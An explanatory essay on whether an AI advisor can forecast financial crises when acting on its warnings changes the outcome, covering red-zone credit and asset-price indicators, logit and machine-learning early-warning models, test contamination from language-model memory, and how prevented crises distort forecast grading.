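# Can an AI Advisor Forecast Financial Crises When Acting on Its Forecasts Changes Them?

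## What a crisis advisor does and how its warnings change events

A financial crisis is an episode of bank runs, widespread bank failures or large emergency rescues. Banks are prone to such episodes because they take deposits, which customers may withdraw on any day, and lend the money out for years as mortgages and business loans. A bank cannot call those loans back at short notice. If enough depositors want their money at once (a bank run), the bank has to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can make it fail even if most of its borrowers would have repaid. The low prices also hurt other banks that own similar assets, and force further selling. Economists call this cycle of forced selling and falling prices a fire sale. When the trouble spreads through the banking system, firms and households that had no part in it cannot borrow, and a recession often follows.

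Crises are rare, and researchers do not fully agree on which events count. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) compares three historical databases for the years since 1950. Depending on the database, a crisis began in between 2.6% and 4% of country-years, or roughly once every 25 to 40 years in an average country. One database lists UK crises starting in 1973, 1991 and 2008, while another adds 1984 and 1995. Most of the compilers worked from written accounts of runs, failures and rescues, but those who made the newest list also looked at bank share prices. Anyone grading crisis forecasts therefore needs to define a crisis first.

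An early-warning indicator is a variable or model output meant to signal a higher chance of crisis months or years ahead. Fast growth in borrowing is the best-known example. When households or firms borrow much more than usual while house or share prices climb, a growing number of borrowers can repay only if prices stay high. Greenwood and colleagues call it a "red zone" when credit and asset prices have both grown fast over the previous three years.

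A government that sees the danger in time has tools for dealing with it. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, often by making banks hold more capital during booms. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with £100 of loans, £95 of deposits and £5 of capital would owe more than it owns if it lost £6 on its loans. With £92 of deposits and £8 of capital, it would survive the same loss. Regulators can also limit how much a household may borrow relative to its income, and a central bank can raise interest rates, though that slows the whole economy along with the risky part of it. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, banks that must hold more capital may lend less or charge more for loans, which brings no benefit if the boom would have ended harmlessly anyway.

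### Forecasting, advising and deciding

An AI crisis advisor would use the data regulators collect (balance sheets, loan records, market prices, perhaps news reports) to estimate the risk of a crisis, identify where it lies and suggest a response to policymakers. In *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the finance professor Antonio Coppola points out that regulators can now see balance sheets throughout the financial system. He expects predictive models to turn this data into "granular signals of where financial vulnerabilities are", including at hedge funds, pension funds and other institutions outside ordinary banking.

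A crisis advisor might report that a country is several times more likely than usual to have a crisis within three years, that most of the danger comes from a handful of mortgage lenders that borrow from week to week, and that extra capital at those lenders would remove most of it. A model could learn to estimate the risk from past data, and it could identify the weak lenders from current balance sheets. The claim about extra capital is harder to support because it concerns the effect of an action the regulator has not yet taken. According to the SIEPR article, a model may identify where a problem is developing without showing whether a particular policy would fix it.

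Forecasting, advising and deciding are separate jobs, even when one system or committee does all three. Forecasting means stating how likely an event is. A crisis advisor has to estimate at least two probabilities. The no-action forecast is the probability of a crisis if nobody responds to the warning, and a conditional forecast is the probability given a named policy action. Advising means recommending one of the available actions, which requires conditional forecasts and a view of each action's drawbacks and how much the policymaker wants to avoid a crisis. Deciding means choosing an action, with the legal power to carry it out and the duty to answer for it.

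Central bankers tend to want people to make the final decisions. "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people," one of them told the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar*. This is hard to maintain, because a committee that has never turned down a recommendation has in practice given the decision away, whatever its formal powers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, expects human control to come under pressure. According to its report *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), most central banks are likely to use "copilots" in the near term, which are assistants built on language models that support staff who remain in charge. Autonomous agents could take over narrowly defined tasks in the medium term.

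### What central banks use now

AI is gaining "significant interest" among central banks across a wide range of activities, according to Cova (2026) in *AI readiness in central banks*, which the BIS published in October. In a late 2024 survey that the BIS cites, only 5% of central banks had not discussed AI for internal use. The trade publication Central Banking asked economics departments how much AI was affecting their work, and the average answer was three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 (*Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, 2026). However, the forum's survey of ten central banks found that AI was not a core part of operations at most of them.

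The BIS sorts the existing uses of AI into four areas: compiling statistics, analysis for monetary policy, oversight of payment systems, and supervision and financial stability. Much of the work in the last area is closer to clerical help or bank inspection than to crisis forecasting. The US Federal Reserve has a tool called LEX that finds relevant passages in millions of supervisory files, and the Central Bank of Brazil has one called ADAM that identifies borrowers whose lenders have understated the likely losses. The BIS thinks AI "can help craft early warning indicators", but crises are rare and each is different, so there is little data for methods that need a great deal of it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) adds that policymakers have trouble acting on the output of a "black box", meaning a model whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

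*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of market stress. When tested on data not used in its training, the model identified elevated risk three months before the banking turmoil of March 2023. It also identified the factors driving that risk. This result doesn't show that any authority acts on such a model.

The clearest official use of machine learning for crisis warnings is at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in difficulty. The IMF's *How to Assess Country Risk* (2021) presents machine-learning models for its Vulnerability Exercise, a regular assessment of near-term economic risks, not only banking crises, in every member country. The evidence for central banks is thinner. On an undated page, *Machine learning to identify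 bank distress*, the software developer Silo AI states that its early-warning model is still used for policy purposes and that its results appear regularly in the European Central Bank's Macroprudential Bulletin. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it is a reason not to rule out that central banks use machine learning for warnings. A full advisor, which would also recommend a response, remains a proposal. Coppola judged in March 2026 that AI-driven macroprudential regulation had not arrived and needed much more research. Any assessment of how an advisor would perform must therefore rely on older indicators, theory and models that researchers have run on past data.

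### Two routes from a warning to its outcome

Economic forecasts, unlike forecasts of rain, can change what they predict, because the people whose behaviour they concern can hear them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made this point in 1928, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). He held that any forecast published with authority and reach would alter the economic activity it described, and concluded that sound economic forecasting was impossible. His conclusion is much more open to dispute than his premise. Machine learning researchers now use the term "performative prediction" when a forecast or model influences what it predicts.

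A crisis warning can change the outcome by prompting policymakers to act. Suppose the advisor reports a high risk, and the central bank believes it and raises the capital requirement. Banks respond by raising money from shareholders, retaining profits or making fewer new loans. Some months later, the boom has slowed and the banks have more capital, so a fall in house prices that would have caused several of them to fail no longer does.

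A warning can also change events through the market, without a decision by any official. Depositors who learn of it may move their money. Firms that lend to banks for a week at a time may decline to renew, and investors may sell bank shares or the assets that banks hold. Each is acting prudently, but together they can cause the run or fire sale they feared. These reactions may also be getting faster. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents acting for customers could speed up deposit runs. A capital requirement takes months to work, so depositors could easily withdraw their money before it takes effect.

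Market reactions to a warning can make a crisis more or less likely. A bank that reads the warning may cut its risky lending, which makes a crisis less likely. Another may take on more of the assets in question because it expects the authorities to step in if they fail. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because one expects to be protected from the consequences.

A forecast is self-defeating if announcing it makes it less likely to come true, and self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the prediction defeats itself. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A crisis warning can do both at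 once. It tends to defeat itself when policymakers act on it to prevent the crisis, and to fulfil itself when frightened depositors withdraw their money. Which effect is larger depends on who hears the warning, how much they trust it and how quickly they can act.

A confidential warning to a central bank can still affect markets through the policy it prompts. Depositors have not read the report, but they can see what the central bank does next, and a sudden rise in capital requirements can alert them much as an announcement would. The report therefore falls somewhere between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can change events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this distinction to two economists of the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

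### The running example

A country in the red zone has a 40% chance of a financial crisis within the next three years, compared with 7% in normal times. We assume here that timely action, such as a higher capital requirement, cuts the 40% to 10%.

Greenwood and colleagues estimated the 40% and the 7% from the records of 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. The 10% is illustrative and doesn't come from a study. It is slightly higher than 7%, assuming that action makes a boom safer but not as safe as normal times, and that depositors and lenders stay calm. The example also treats 40% as the no-action forecast, but some of the governments in the historical record probably did respond to their booms. If their responses helped, the chance of a crisis when nobody responds is higher than 40%.

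Among a hundred such countries, about 40 would have a crisis if no government acted, and about 10 would if they all did. Acting therefore prevents about 30 crises, but the roughly 60 countries that would have avoided one anyway also bear the cost of the policy.

Whether an advisor should recommend action depends on what the action costs. Suppose a crisis would destroy 10% of a year's national income, while requiring banks to hold extra capital would cost 1% in lost lending and investment (both figures are invented). If the requirement lowers the chance of a crisis from 40% to 10%, it prevents an expected loss of 3% of a year's income (30% of 10%). That is more than the 1% cost, so the advisor should recommend it. If the requirement cost 4%, the advisor should recommend against it. With this reduction in risk, acting is worthwhile when it costs less than three-tenths of what a crisis would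 cost. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a good advisor has to estimate costs as well as forecast accurately.

If the advisor announces a 40% risk of crisis in all hundred countries and every government acts, about ten crises follow. Compared with those events, its forecasts will appear to have overstated the risk fourfold, although its warnings prevented thirty crises. Market reactions can produce the opposite result, in which a warning frightens depositors into a run and the forecast scores well for a crisis it helped to cause. The first question about a crisis advisor is therefore whether it can stay accurate once policymakers and markets respond to its forecasts. The second is whether it can keep serving the policymaker's aims, since the forecast that scores best may not be the one that does the most good.

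## How well past indicators predicted crises

Most early-warning systems use one of two methods. In the signals approach, an analyst chooses a variable such as credit growth, sets a threshold, and issues a warning whenever the variable crosses it. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart used this approach in an influential 1999 study of banking and currency crises. Anyone with the published data can check such a warning, but it doesn't reflect how far the variable is past the threshold.

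A logit model turns several variables into one probability. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score with an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) fitted a logit model to data from 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016. The model estimates the probability that a crisis will begin between five and twelve quarters ahead. When every variable is at its average, z (the log-odds) is −2.77 and the probability is about 6%. If credit and house prices are both far above their long-run trends (two standard deviations above average, which happens only a few times in a hundred), z rises to −0.86 and the probability to 30%.

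Someone still has to decide what probability should trigger a warning. A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. When Beutel and colleagues gave equal weight to the rates of missed crises and false alarms, the best threshold for their full sample was about 11%. At that threshold, the model gave a warning in 70% of the quarters five to twelve quarters before a crisis and in 18% of calm quarters. Only 29% of its warnings were right.

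An indicator can catch most crises and still give mostly false alarms, because calm years vastly outnumber crises. Suppose that crises begin in 4% of country-years, and that an indicator catches 80% of them but also fires in 20% of calm years. In 1,000 country-years, it would catch 32 of the 40 crises and fire in 192 of the 960 calm years. Only 32 of its 224 warnings, or about 14%, would be right. To be right half the time while still catching 32 crises, it could fire in only 32 calm years, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

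A warning that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated risk of a crisis from 4% to 14%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to 1%. Whether a 14% risk justifies acting depends on the downsides of acting.

### What the red zone caught and missed

Greenwood and colleagues applied the signals approach to two variables at once in a sample containing 50 crises. A country enters the red zone when its debt relative to GDP has risen more over the previous three years than in 80% of country-years in the sample, and its inflation-adjusted asset prices have risen more than in two-thirds of them. The researchers run the test separately for businesses, using business debt and share prices, and for households, using household debt and house prices. The cutoffs for businesses are a rise in debt of 9% of GDP and a rise in share prices of about 30%. For households,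 they are 7.6% of GDP and about 13.5%.

The 40% in the running example approximates two results. A crisis began within three years after 34 of the 75 country-years in the business red zone (45%) and after 42 of the 114 in the household red zone (37%). These country-years provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a boom usually keeps a country in the zone for several years in a row, and each percentage is based on only about twenty separate crises.

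Credit growth alone is a much weaker guide. When business debt grew very fast but share prices rose only moderately, the three-year chance of a crisis was 19%. When share prices grew fast and debt moderately, it was 11%. When both grew that fast, it was 45%. Greenwood and colleagues think this supports an account of crises associated with the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, in which optimism during a boom leads people to borrow too much against assets whose prices then fall.

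The red zone missed 18 of the 50 crises, even when a warning in either sector counted. Many of the missed crises almost met its criteria, so Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone", which requires debt growth in the top 40% and price growth in the top two-thirds. The table shows the trade-offs of each rule.

| Rule | Warnings with a crisis within three years | Crises caught | Non-crisis years with a warning in the previous three years |
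|---|---|---|---|
| Both sectors in the red zone | 79% | 7 of 44 | 3% |
| Business red zone | 45% | 20 of 50 | 11% |
| Household red zone | 37% | 21 of 44 | 16% |
| Either sector in the red zone | 36% | 32 of 50 | 21% |
| Either sector in the yellow zone | 20% | 41 of 50 | 59% |

The strictest rule was right in 15 of its 19 warnings, but it would have missed most crises. The loosest rule catches four in five crises, but its warnings would also have been in effect during most calm years. Even the yellow zone missed nine crises. Seven of those came soon after an earlier crisis, as in Japan in 1997 and 2001, when there was no new boom to detect.

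The cutoffs in the table come from the whole sample, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. When Greenwood and colleagues recalculated them each year from past data only, the signal was somewhat weaker but still strong, with the extra risk in the red zone falling from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. The household signal also applied less widely, since it worked in rich countries but had almost no predictive value in the small sample of developing countries.

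### How high a risk justifies action

Greenwood and colleagues also ask when a government should act on such a warning. They assume that a crisis costs 150% of one year's GDP in total, because output usually grows again afterwards but does not return to its old path. (The running example used an invented figure of 10%.) They consider a forceful policy, such as a large rise in capital requirements, that makes a coming crisis 30% less severe but lowers GDP by 1% for two years if no crisis was coming. From these figures, they conclude that policymakers should act once the chance of a crisis within three years exceeds 31%, as it does in the red zone.

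The 31% is the average success rate of all the warnings that the best rule would produce, and the chance of a crisis is much lower for the weakest of them. Under the same assumptions, the policy breaks even on a single decision when the chance of a crisis is a little over 4%, because it saves 45% of a year's GDP (30% of 150%) if a crisis is coming and wastes 2% if not. The ordinary risk of a crisis is also about 4% in any one year, or about 12% over three years. An advisor that estimates a separate probability for each country should compare it with the break-even figure rather than with 31%.

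The answer depends a lot on the assumed cost of a crisis. If a crisis cost only 10% of a year's GDP, the same policy would save 3% if a crisis was coming and waste 2% if not, so it would be worthwhile only above a 40% risk. Greenwood and colleagues argue that never acting on a boom makes sense only if early action would reduce the severity of a crisis by about 2% or less, which they consider implausible. However, they assumed the policy's effect rather than estimating it. They also found that growth was roughly normal after false alarms, and suggest that false alarms may therefore cost little. That finding shows that many booms end harmlessly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a government would lose by suppressing them.

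### The record in 2007 and 2008

Beutel and colleagues note that the first influential early-warning papers, in the 1990s, were more concerned with crises in which a country runs short of foreign currency than with failures of the banking system, the kind of crisis that came in 2007. Those papers also tended to find that crises were hard to predict. But in 2002, five years before the crisis, a BIS study of 34 countries by Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had tended to come before banking crises. This is the main idea behind the red zone.

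The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues estimated that its crisis risk, taking into account how many other countries were also in the zone, rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Germany had no boom of its own, but about a third of the countries in the sample did, and that alone put its estimated risk at 37% in 2007, the year before it had a crisis.

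Officials at the Federal Reserve saw the losses on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) but misjudged how far they would spread. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then its chair, told Congress that the damage to the wider economy and financial markets seemed likely to be contained. Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted" (quoted by Greenwood and colleagues). Bernanke described the event as an old-fashioned bank run in a new form, with institutions rather than individual depositors withdrawing their money. This is a fair description of the panic, which is the hardest part to foresee, but a weaker defence of the failure to foresee trouble in the years before, when household debt and house prices were visibly rising together.

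Others had also missed the 2008 financial crisis. When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics that November, she asked why nobody had noticed it coming (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2020, *Answering the Queen*). The British Academy later replied, blaming a "psychology of denial" and a failure by many clever people to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

To test how well a statistical model would have done, Beutel and colleagues fitted their logit model to data up to mid-2005 and applied it, unchanged, to the following years. It gave a warning in 47 of the 60 quarters that preceded crises and in 22 of 241 calm quarters. This result is good but weaker than it looks. The 60 quarters belong to at most nine national crises, almost all of them parts of one global event. The economists who chose the variables in 2018 also knew what had happened in 2008, even though they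 tried to choose on economic grounds. And crises were unusually common in the test period, which raises the share of warnings that turn out right.

Officials also had reason to distrust the signal. Greenwood and colleagues show that the household red zone's track record was worsening just before 2008, because booms in many countries were setting off warnings and no crises had yet followed. A policymaker who judged the indicator on its recent performance would have trusted it less in 2006 than a decade earlier.

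### Whether machine learning does better

Machine-learning methods could search for more complicated rules than the red zone, a simple rule that people devised. A decision tree sorts past quarters by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit growth was above a certain level. A random forest averages the results of many such trees. The nearest-neighbours method finds the past quarters that most resemble the present one and counts how many of them preceded a crisis. A support vector machine draws a curved boundary between dangerous and calm quarters.

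Beutel and colleagues compared all four with the logit model, using the same ten variables. They scored each model as 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters it missed, minus the share of calm quarters it wrongly flagged. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always or never gives a warning scores 0. The first column of the table shows each model's score on the data used to fit it. The second shows its score on forecasts for mid-2005 to 2016, with the model refitted every quarter on past data only.

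| Method | Score on the data used for fitting | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest explained the past almost perfectly but was useless for forecasting because it was overfitted. A flexible model learns chance features of the crises it was fitted to, along with whatever they have in common. A model that scores 0.99 on past data has probably fitted a lot of noise, since crises are partly due to chance. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical world in which half of all cases have an 80% risk of crisis and the other half a 20% risk. Someone who knew those risks exactly would still miss a fifth of crises and raise false alarms in a fifth of calm cases, for a score of only 0.6.

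The logit model also did best in most of the other tests that Beutel and colleagues ran. But the nearest-neighbours method beat it when both used only credit and asset prices, expressed as growth rates. With only general economic variables, such as growth and inflation, every method did worse than a fixed rule of always or never warning.

Researchers associated with the Bank of England reached the opposite conclusion. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the flexible machine-learning models outperformed logit on data not used to fit them. The dataset covered 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. According to Macro Hive's *can machine learning help predict crises*, it had 2,499 observations before the researchers excluded the world wars, the Great Depression, and each crisis year with the four years after it.

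Fouliard and colleagues combined many models, including logits and random forests, rather than choosing one, with weights that change as evidence comes in. In the basic version of one of their rules, a model's weight shrinks exponentially as its past errors add up. If two models have total errors of 1 and 3, and the learning rate is 1, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. It can take up to twelve quarters to learn whether a crisis warning was right, so the weights always lag behind the models' performance. Fouliard and colleagues report that the combination predicted crises up to twelve quarters ahead, with few false alarms, in seven countries between 1985 and 2019, and did better than the individual models.

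This method is mathematically guaranteed to do about as well, in the long run, as the best fixed combination of its models. But that may take a very long time when a country has had only a few crises since 1985. If all the models are poor, the combination will be poor too, and Fouliard and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot predict a type of crisis that has never happened, such as one caused by a cyberattack.

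The size and age of the samples explain part of the disagreement. Flexible methods need many examples, and a record that begins in 1870 contains more crises than one that begins in 1970. Beutel and colleagues had only 22 crises, 13 of them before the test period. Dropping the 1970s from their data made even the logit model worse, which suggests that more history helps, although banks in 1890 were very different from banks today.

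How researchers test their models matters as much. A common method, cross-validation, splits the data into several parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the others. But if the fitting data include Spain in early 2006 and the test data include Spain in late 2006, a flexible model can succeed by recognising the same boom. Beutel and colleagues argue that this inflated the results of some earlier studies in which random forests beat logit. In another study that favoured machine learning, more than 95% of the pre-crisis periods fell in the test years, so the first models had almost no crises to learn from. The criticism of cross-validation does not refute the Bank of England result, because Bluwstein and colleagues report an advantage for machine learning in forecasting as well as in other tests on unseen data.

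The choice of score can also change how models rank. One popular measure depends only on whether a model gives higher probabilities before crises than at other times. Fouliard and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if its estimate rose from zero to one in a million before each crisis, even though that rise would be too small for policymakers to notice.

The red zone shows that booms in credit and asset prices are far more dangerous together than separately, so their relationship to crises is not a simple straight line. A decision tree can produce this kind of rule, with a cutoff for each indicator, but finding one reliably from 20 or so crises is difficult. Economists who had read Minsky and Kindleberger had a good idea of which combinations to test, whereas a random forest had to search without that guidance. With short modern samples, a simple model is hard to outperform.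 Machine learning looks more promising on long histories, but the evidence does not yet justify assuming that a more complex advisor will forecast better.

### When a language model remembers the answer

Testing a language model on past crises raises a further problem, because its training data may include the outcomes. Suppose someone gives a current model the US bank and housing figures for mid-2006 and asks how likely a crisis is. Its training data contains thousands of accounts of the September 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which set off the worst of the panic. The model can therefore answer correctly without any skill at judging risk. Telling it to ignore everything after 2006 is a weak safeguard, because it may still use what it learned about later events.

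The cleanest test uses only events that took place after the training data ends. If a model predicts earlier crises very well and later ones poorly, it had probably memorized the earlier ones. But this test is very slow for crises. At a rate of 4% a year, 42 countries would have only three or four crises in two years on average, and because crises cluster, there may well be none.

Researchers can also disguise old episodes by removing names and dates and rescaling the figures, then check whether the model's accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model was relying on memory of the episodes. A small fall is weaker evidence against this, because a distinctive episode may still be recognisable. Few countries, for example, have had a banking system as large relative to the economy as Iceland's in 2007. A more thorough solution is to train a separate model only on text from before a given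 date. This is expensive, and less text is available for earlier dates, so the result may be a weaker model than the one a central bank would use. Publishing forecasts and waiting for the outcomes avoids all these difficulties, but takes decades for rare events.

Human researchers have a milder version of the same problem, since everyone who designs an indicator today knows about 2008. Greenwood and colleagues worry less about it because the theory behind the red zone is far older than the rival view that crises are unpredictable. Fouliard and colleagues argue that their variables would have occurred to anyone who had read the economist Irving Fisher's 1933 work on debt and depressions. These defences are reasonable for a rule with two variables, but they are harder to make for a language model, whose reasons for a forecast may be impossible to trace.

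### Fragile or about to fail

There is much better evidence that indicators can detect a fragile financial system than that they can predict when a crisis will start. In the business red zone, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three. In the household red zone, it was 14%, 26% and 37%. Because the risk is spread fairly evenly over the three years, the indicator can identify a dangerous period but not a particular year within it.

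The US crisis began in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the warnings for 2004, 2005 and 2006 therefore count as correct and those for 2002 and 2003 as false alarms, even though all five concerned the same boom. A regulator who had acted in 2002 would have been told for four years that there was no danger.

Beutel and colleagues forecast a two-year window rather than an exact date because they think the start of a crisis depends largely on shocks that nobody can foresee. Their logit model never put the probability of a crisis above 90%. Fouliard and colleagues say that indicators drawn from market prices tend to move when a crisis is already under way. Aquilina and colleagues' model warned of the March 2023 turmoil three months ahead, which is more encouraging for short-range forecasting, but this was a single episode of stress and a different kind of event.

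The two kinds of forecast suit different policy tools. According to Fouliard and colleagues, regulators take several quarters to decide to raise capital requirements, and banks then typically have about a year to comply. A warning three months ahead comes too late for that, though it could help a central bank prepare emergency loans. A red-zone warning leaves enough time to build up capital, if the regulator is willing to act without knowing the date of the crisis and to keep the requirement in place while no crisis occurs.

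## What accuracy means when warnings are heeded

Suppose the advisor issues a red-zone warning and puts the risk of a crisis at 40%. A regulator responds by keeping an extra capital requirement in place for three years, and no crisis comes. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on what the 40% referred to. There are at least three possibilities: a no-action forecast, a conditional forecast for the policy the regulator chose, or an overall forecast, meaning the probability of a crisis given whatever policymakers are likely to do.

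In the running example, where action cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, the overall forecast depends on the chance q that the government acts:

overall probability = 40% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

This comes to 25% for a government that is as likely to act as not, and 13% for one that acts nine times in ten.

Doctors face the same ambiguity. A patient with very high blood pressure may have a fairly low overall risk of a stroke because the doctor is sure to treat it, but that low figure is not a reason to withhold treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) concludes that the risk without treatment can inform the decision to start treatment, while a risk estimate that assumes the usual treatment cannot. The second kind of estimate also becomes inaccurate when doctors change how they treat patients, just as the 25% above becomes 13% when governments become more willing to act.

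*Prediction under interventions* (2023) gives a formal definition of a conditional forecast:

R^a(τ | X) = Pr(T^a < τ | X)

Here a is a plan of treatment, T^a is the time at which the event would happen under that plan, τ is the forecast horizon, and X is everything the forecaster knows at the start. For a crisis advisor, X would include the fact that the country is in the red zone, and τ would be three years. The no-action forecast is the case where the plan is to do nothing. A plan covers the whole period, so raising the capital requirement for three years needs a separate forecast from raising it for one.

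| Forecast | Value in the running example | Decision that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No-action | 40% | Whether the danger is large enough to look for a response |
| Conditional | 10% with the higher capital requirement, and a separate figure for any other measure | Whether to act, and with which measure (compared with the no-action forecast) |
| Overall | 25% if half of governments act | How much money to set aside for rescues |

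An advisor can be right about how often crises occur but wrong about the risk of not acting. If red-zone governments face a 40% risk of crisis without action and a 10% risk with it, and half of a hundred such governments act, 25 crises follow. An advisor that announced 25% every time would match the record exactly, while one that announced 40% would seem to have exaggerated. But a government that took 25% as its risk without action would think that acting removes 15 percentage points of risk, when it removes 30. If a crisis costs 10% of a year's income and the policy costs 2%, that government would decline to act because it would expect to avoid losses of only 1.5% of income, when the correct figure is 3%.

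In *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, the IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) argued that warnings should come with a clear set of policy options and an account of their trade-offs. This is close to asking for conditional forecasts, which is a harder task than the one on which researchers usually grade early-warning models.

### How prevented crises become false alarms

*Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) sets out the usual table for grading warnings, which has four categories. A warning is a correct call if a crisis follows and a false alarm if a calm period follows. Silence is a missed crisis if a crisis follows and a correct silence if not. The table has no category for a crisis that a warning helped to prevent.

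If all hundred governments in the running example act, the table will count 10 warnings as correct and 90 as false alarms. About 30 of those 90 will have been warnings of crises that the governments then prevented, but nobody can tell which ones.

The mistake does more damage if someone refits the model to these records. The refitted model will estimate the risk in the red zone at 10%, barely above the 7% in normal times. Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend that policymakers set the warning threshold in advance, based on how bad they consider a missed crisis relative to a false alarm. A regulator who considers it four times as bad, for instance, would set the threshold at 20%. The original model's estimate of 40% would then trigger a warning, but the refitted model's 10% would not. Governments would stop acting in the red zone, and about 40 of the next hundred episodes would end in crisis.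 Refitting the model again would raise the estimate, but only after those crises had happened.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem for risk scores in general, which can become "victims of their own success". Developers have good reason to prefer recent data, because old relationships weaken as the world changes. But once a score is in use, its own warnings affect the recent data.

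A worse record can therefore be a sign that the forecasts helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) notes that when a model in use becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases, this may indicate that its use is beneficial. Its main concern is the opposite case, a model that still scores well while its use does harm. Suppose the capital requirement had no effect on crises. Forty of the hundred countries would have a crisis, the 40% forecast would look perfectly calibrated, and every government would have paid for a useless policy because of it.

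### The outcome nobody sees

The obvious correction is to grade the no-action forecast against what would have happened without action, but we can't observe that outcome in a country whose government has acted.

Older data help only partly, because they include both governments that acted on the danger and governments that didn't. Suppose that a third of the governments behind the 40% figure acted, and that this brought their risk down to 10%. The risk among the others must then have been 55%, since two-thirds of 55% plus one-third of 10% is 40%. If the two groups were equally at risk to begin with, the true no-action forecast would also be 55%. The one-third is invented, and nobody knows the real share.

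*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) states that estimating risk without treatment from such data requires, at a minimum, that some cases went untreated. If every government followed an AI advisor's advice, the advisor would gradually lose the evidence it needs to forecast what happens without action.

Even when some governments act and others do not, the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose that without action, half of the hundred red-zone countries have a 60% risk of crisis and the other half have a 20% risk, and that action always cuts the risk by three-quarters. If only the governments in greater danger act, their risk falls to 15%, while the others stay at 20%. Simply comparing the two groups would suggest that action lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, although it lowered the risk by 45 points in the countries that acted.

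### How much action lowers the risk

This matters only to the extent that acting on warnings prevents crises. If macroprudential policy had no effect, crises would follow heeded and ignored warnings equally often, and the ordinary grading table would be adequate. Researchers have tried to measure the effect mainly by comparing similar episodes with and without action, and by studying policy changes that regulators made for unrelated reasons.

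Economists at the BIS took the comparative approach in *Prudential policy and financial dominance*, using 92 episodes since 1990 in which central banks raised interest rates substantially, which often strains borrowers and banks. Banking crises within three years were about 15 percentage points less frequent where regulators had, on balance, tightened the rules for banks and borrowers in the two years before or after the first rise. Further tests that accounted for debt levels and the change in inflation also linked tighter rules to fewer crises, and the benefit was larger when debt was high.

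The direction of any bias is unclear. Regulators who tighten because they see trouble coming will have riskier episodes on average, which would make tightening look less useful than it is. But regulators tend to loosen rules during periods of stress, as the BIS economists note. A crisis soon after the first rate rise could therefore lead them to loosen, moving the episode into the group without tightening and exaggerating the benefit. This is less of a concern for tightening before the first rise, where the economists also found a benefit. Their index also weights every measure equally, so raising a capital requirement from 1% to 2% counts the same as raising it from 1% to 5%.

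In *Macroprudential Policies, Economic Growth and Banking Crises*, Belkhir, Ben Naceur and colleagues used annual data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2017 to relate the probability of a banking crisis to how many of twelve macroprudential tools a country had in use the year before. One additional tool was associated with a probability 7.3 percentage points lower on average. The difference was 8.8 points in emerging economies and 5.2 in advanced ones, though the latter was not statistically significant.

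They also found that one more tool went with economic growth about 0.24 points lower, and slower growth makes banking crises more likely. By their estimates, each point of lost growth adds about 2.3 points to the probability of a crisis, so the slower growth would offset the tool's benefit by roughly half a point in the first year. Their fuller analysis, which follows both effects over time, also found that the stabilising effect is larger.

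The model behind the 7.3-point estimate accounts for permanent differences between countries, but it does not make the adoption of a tool random. Countries that had no crisis in the period drop out of the estimate, which leaves 629 of 2,057 observations. Advanced economies were in crisis in 14% of the country-years, so the measure evidently counts every year of a crisis, not only the first. The 7.3 points therefore cannot replace the three-year figures in the running example.

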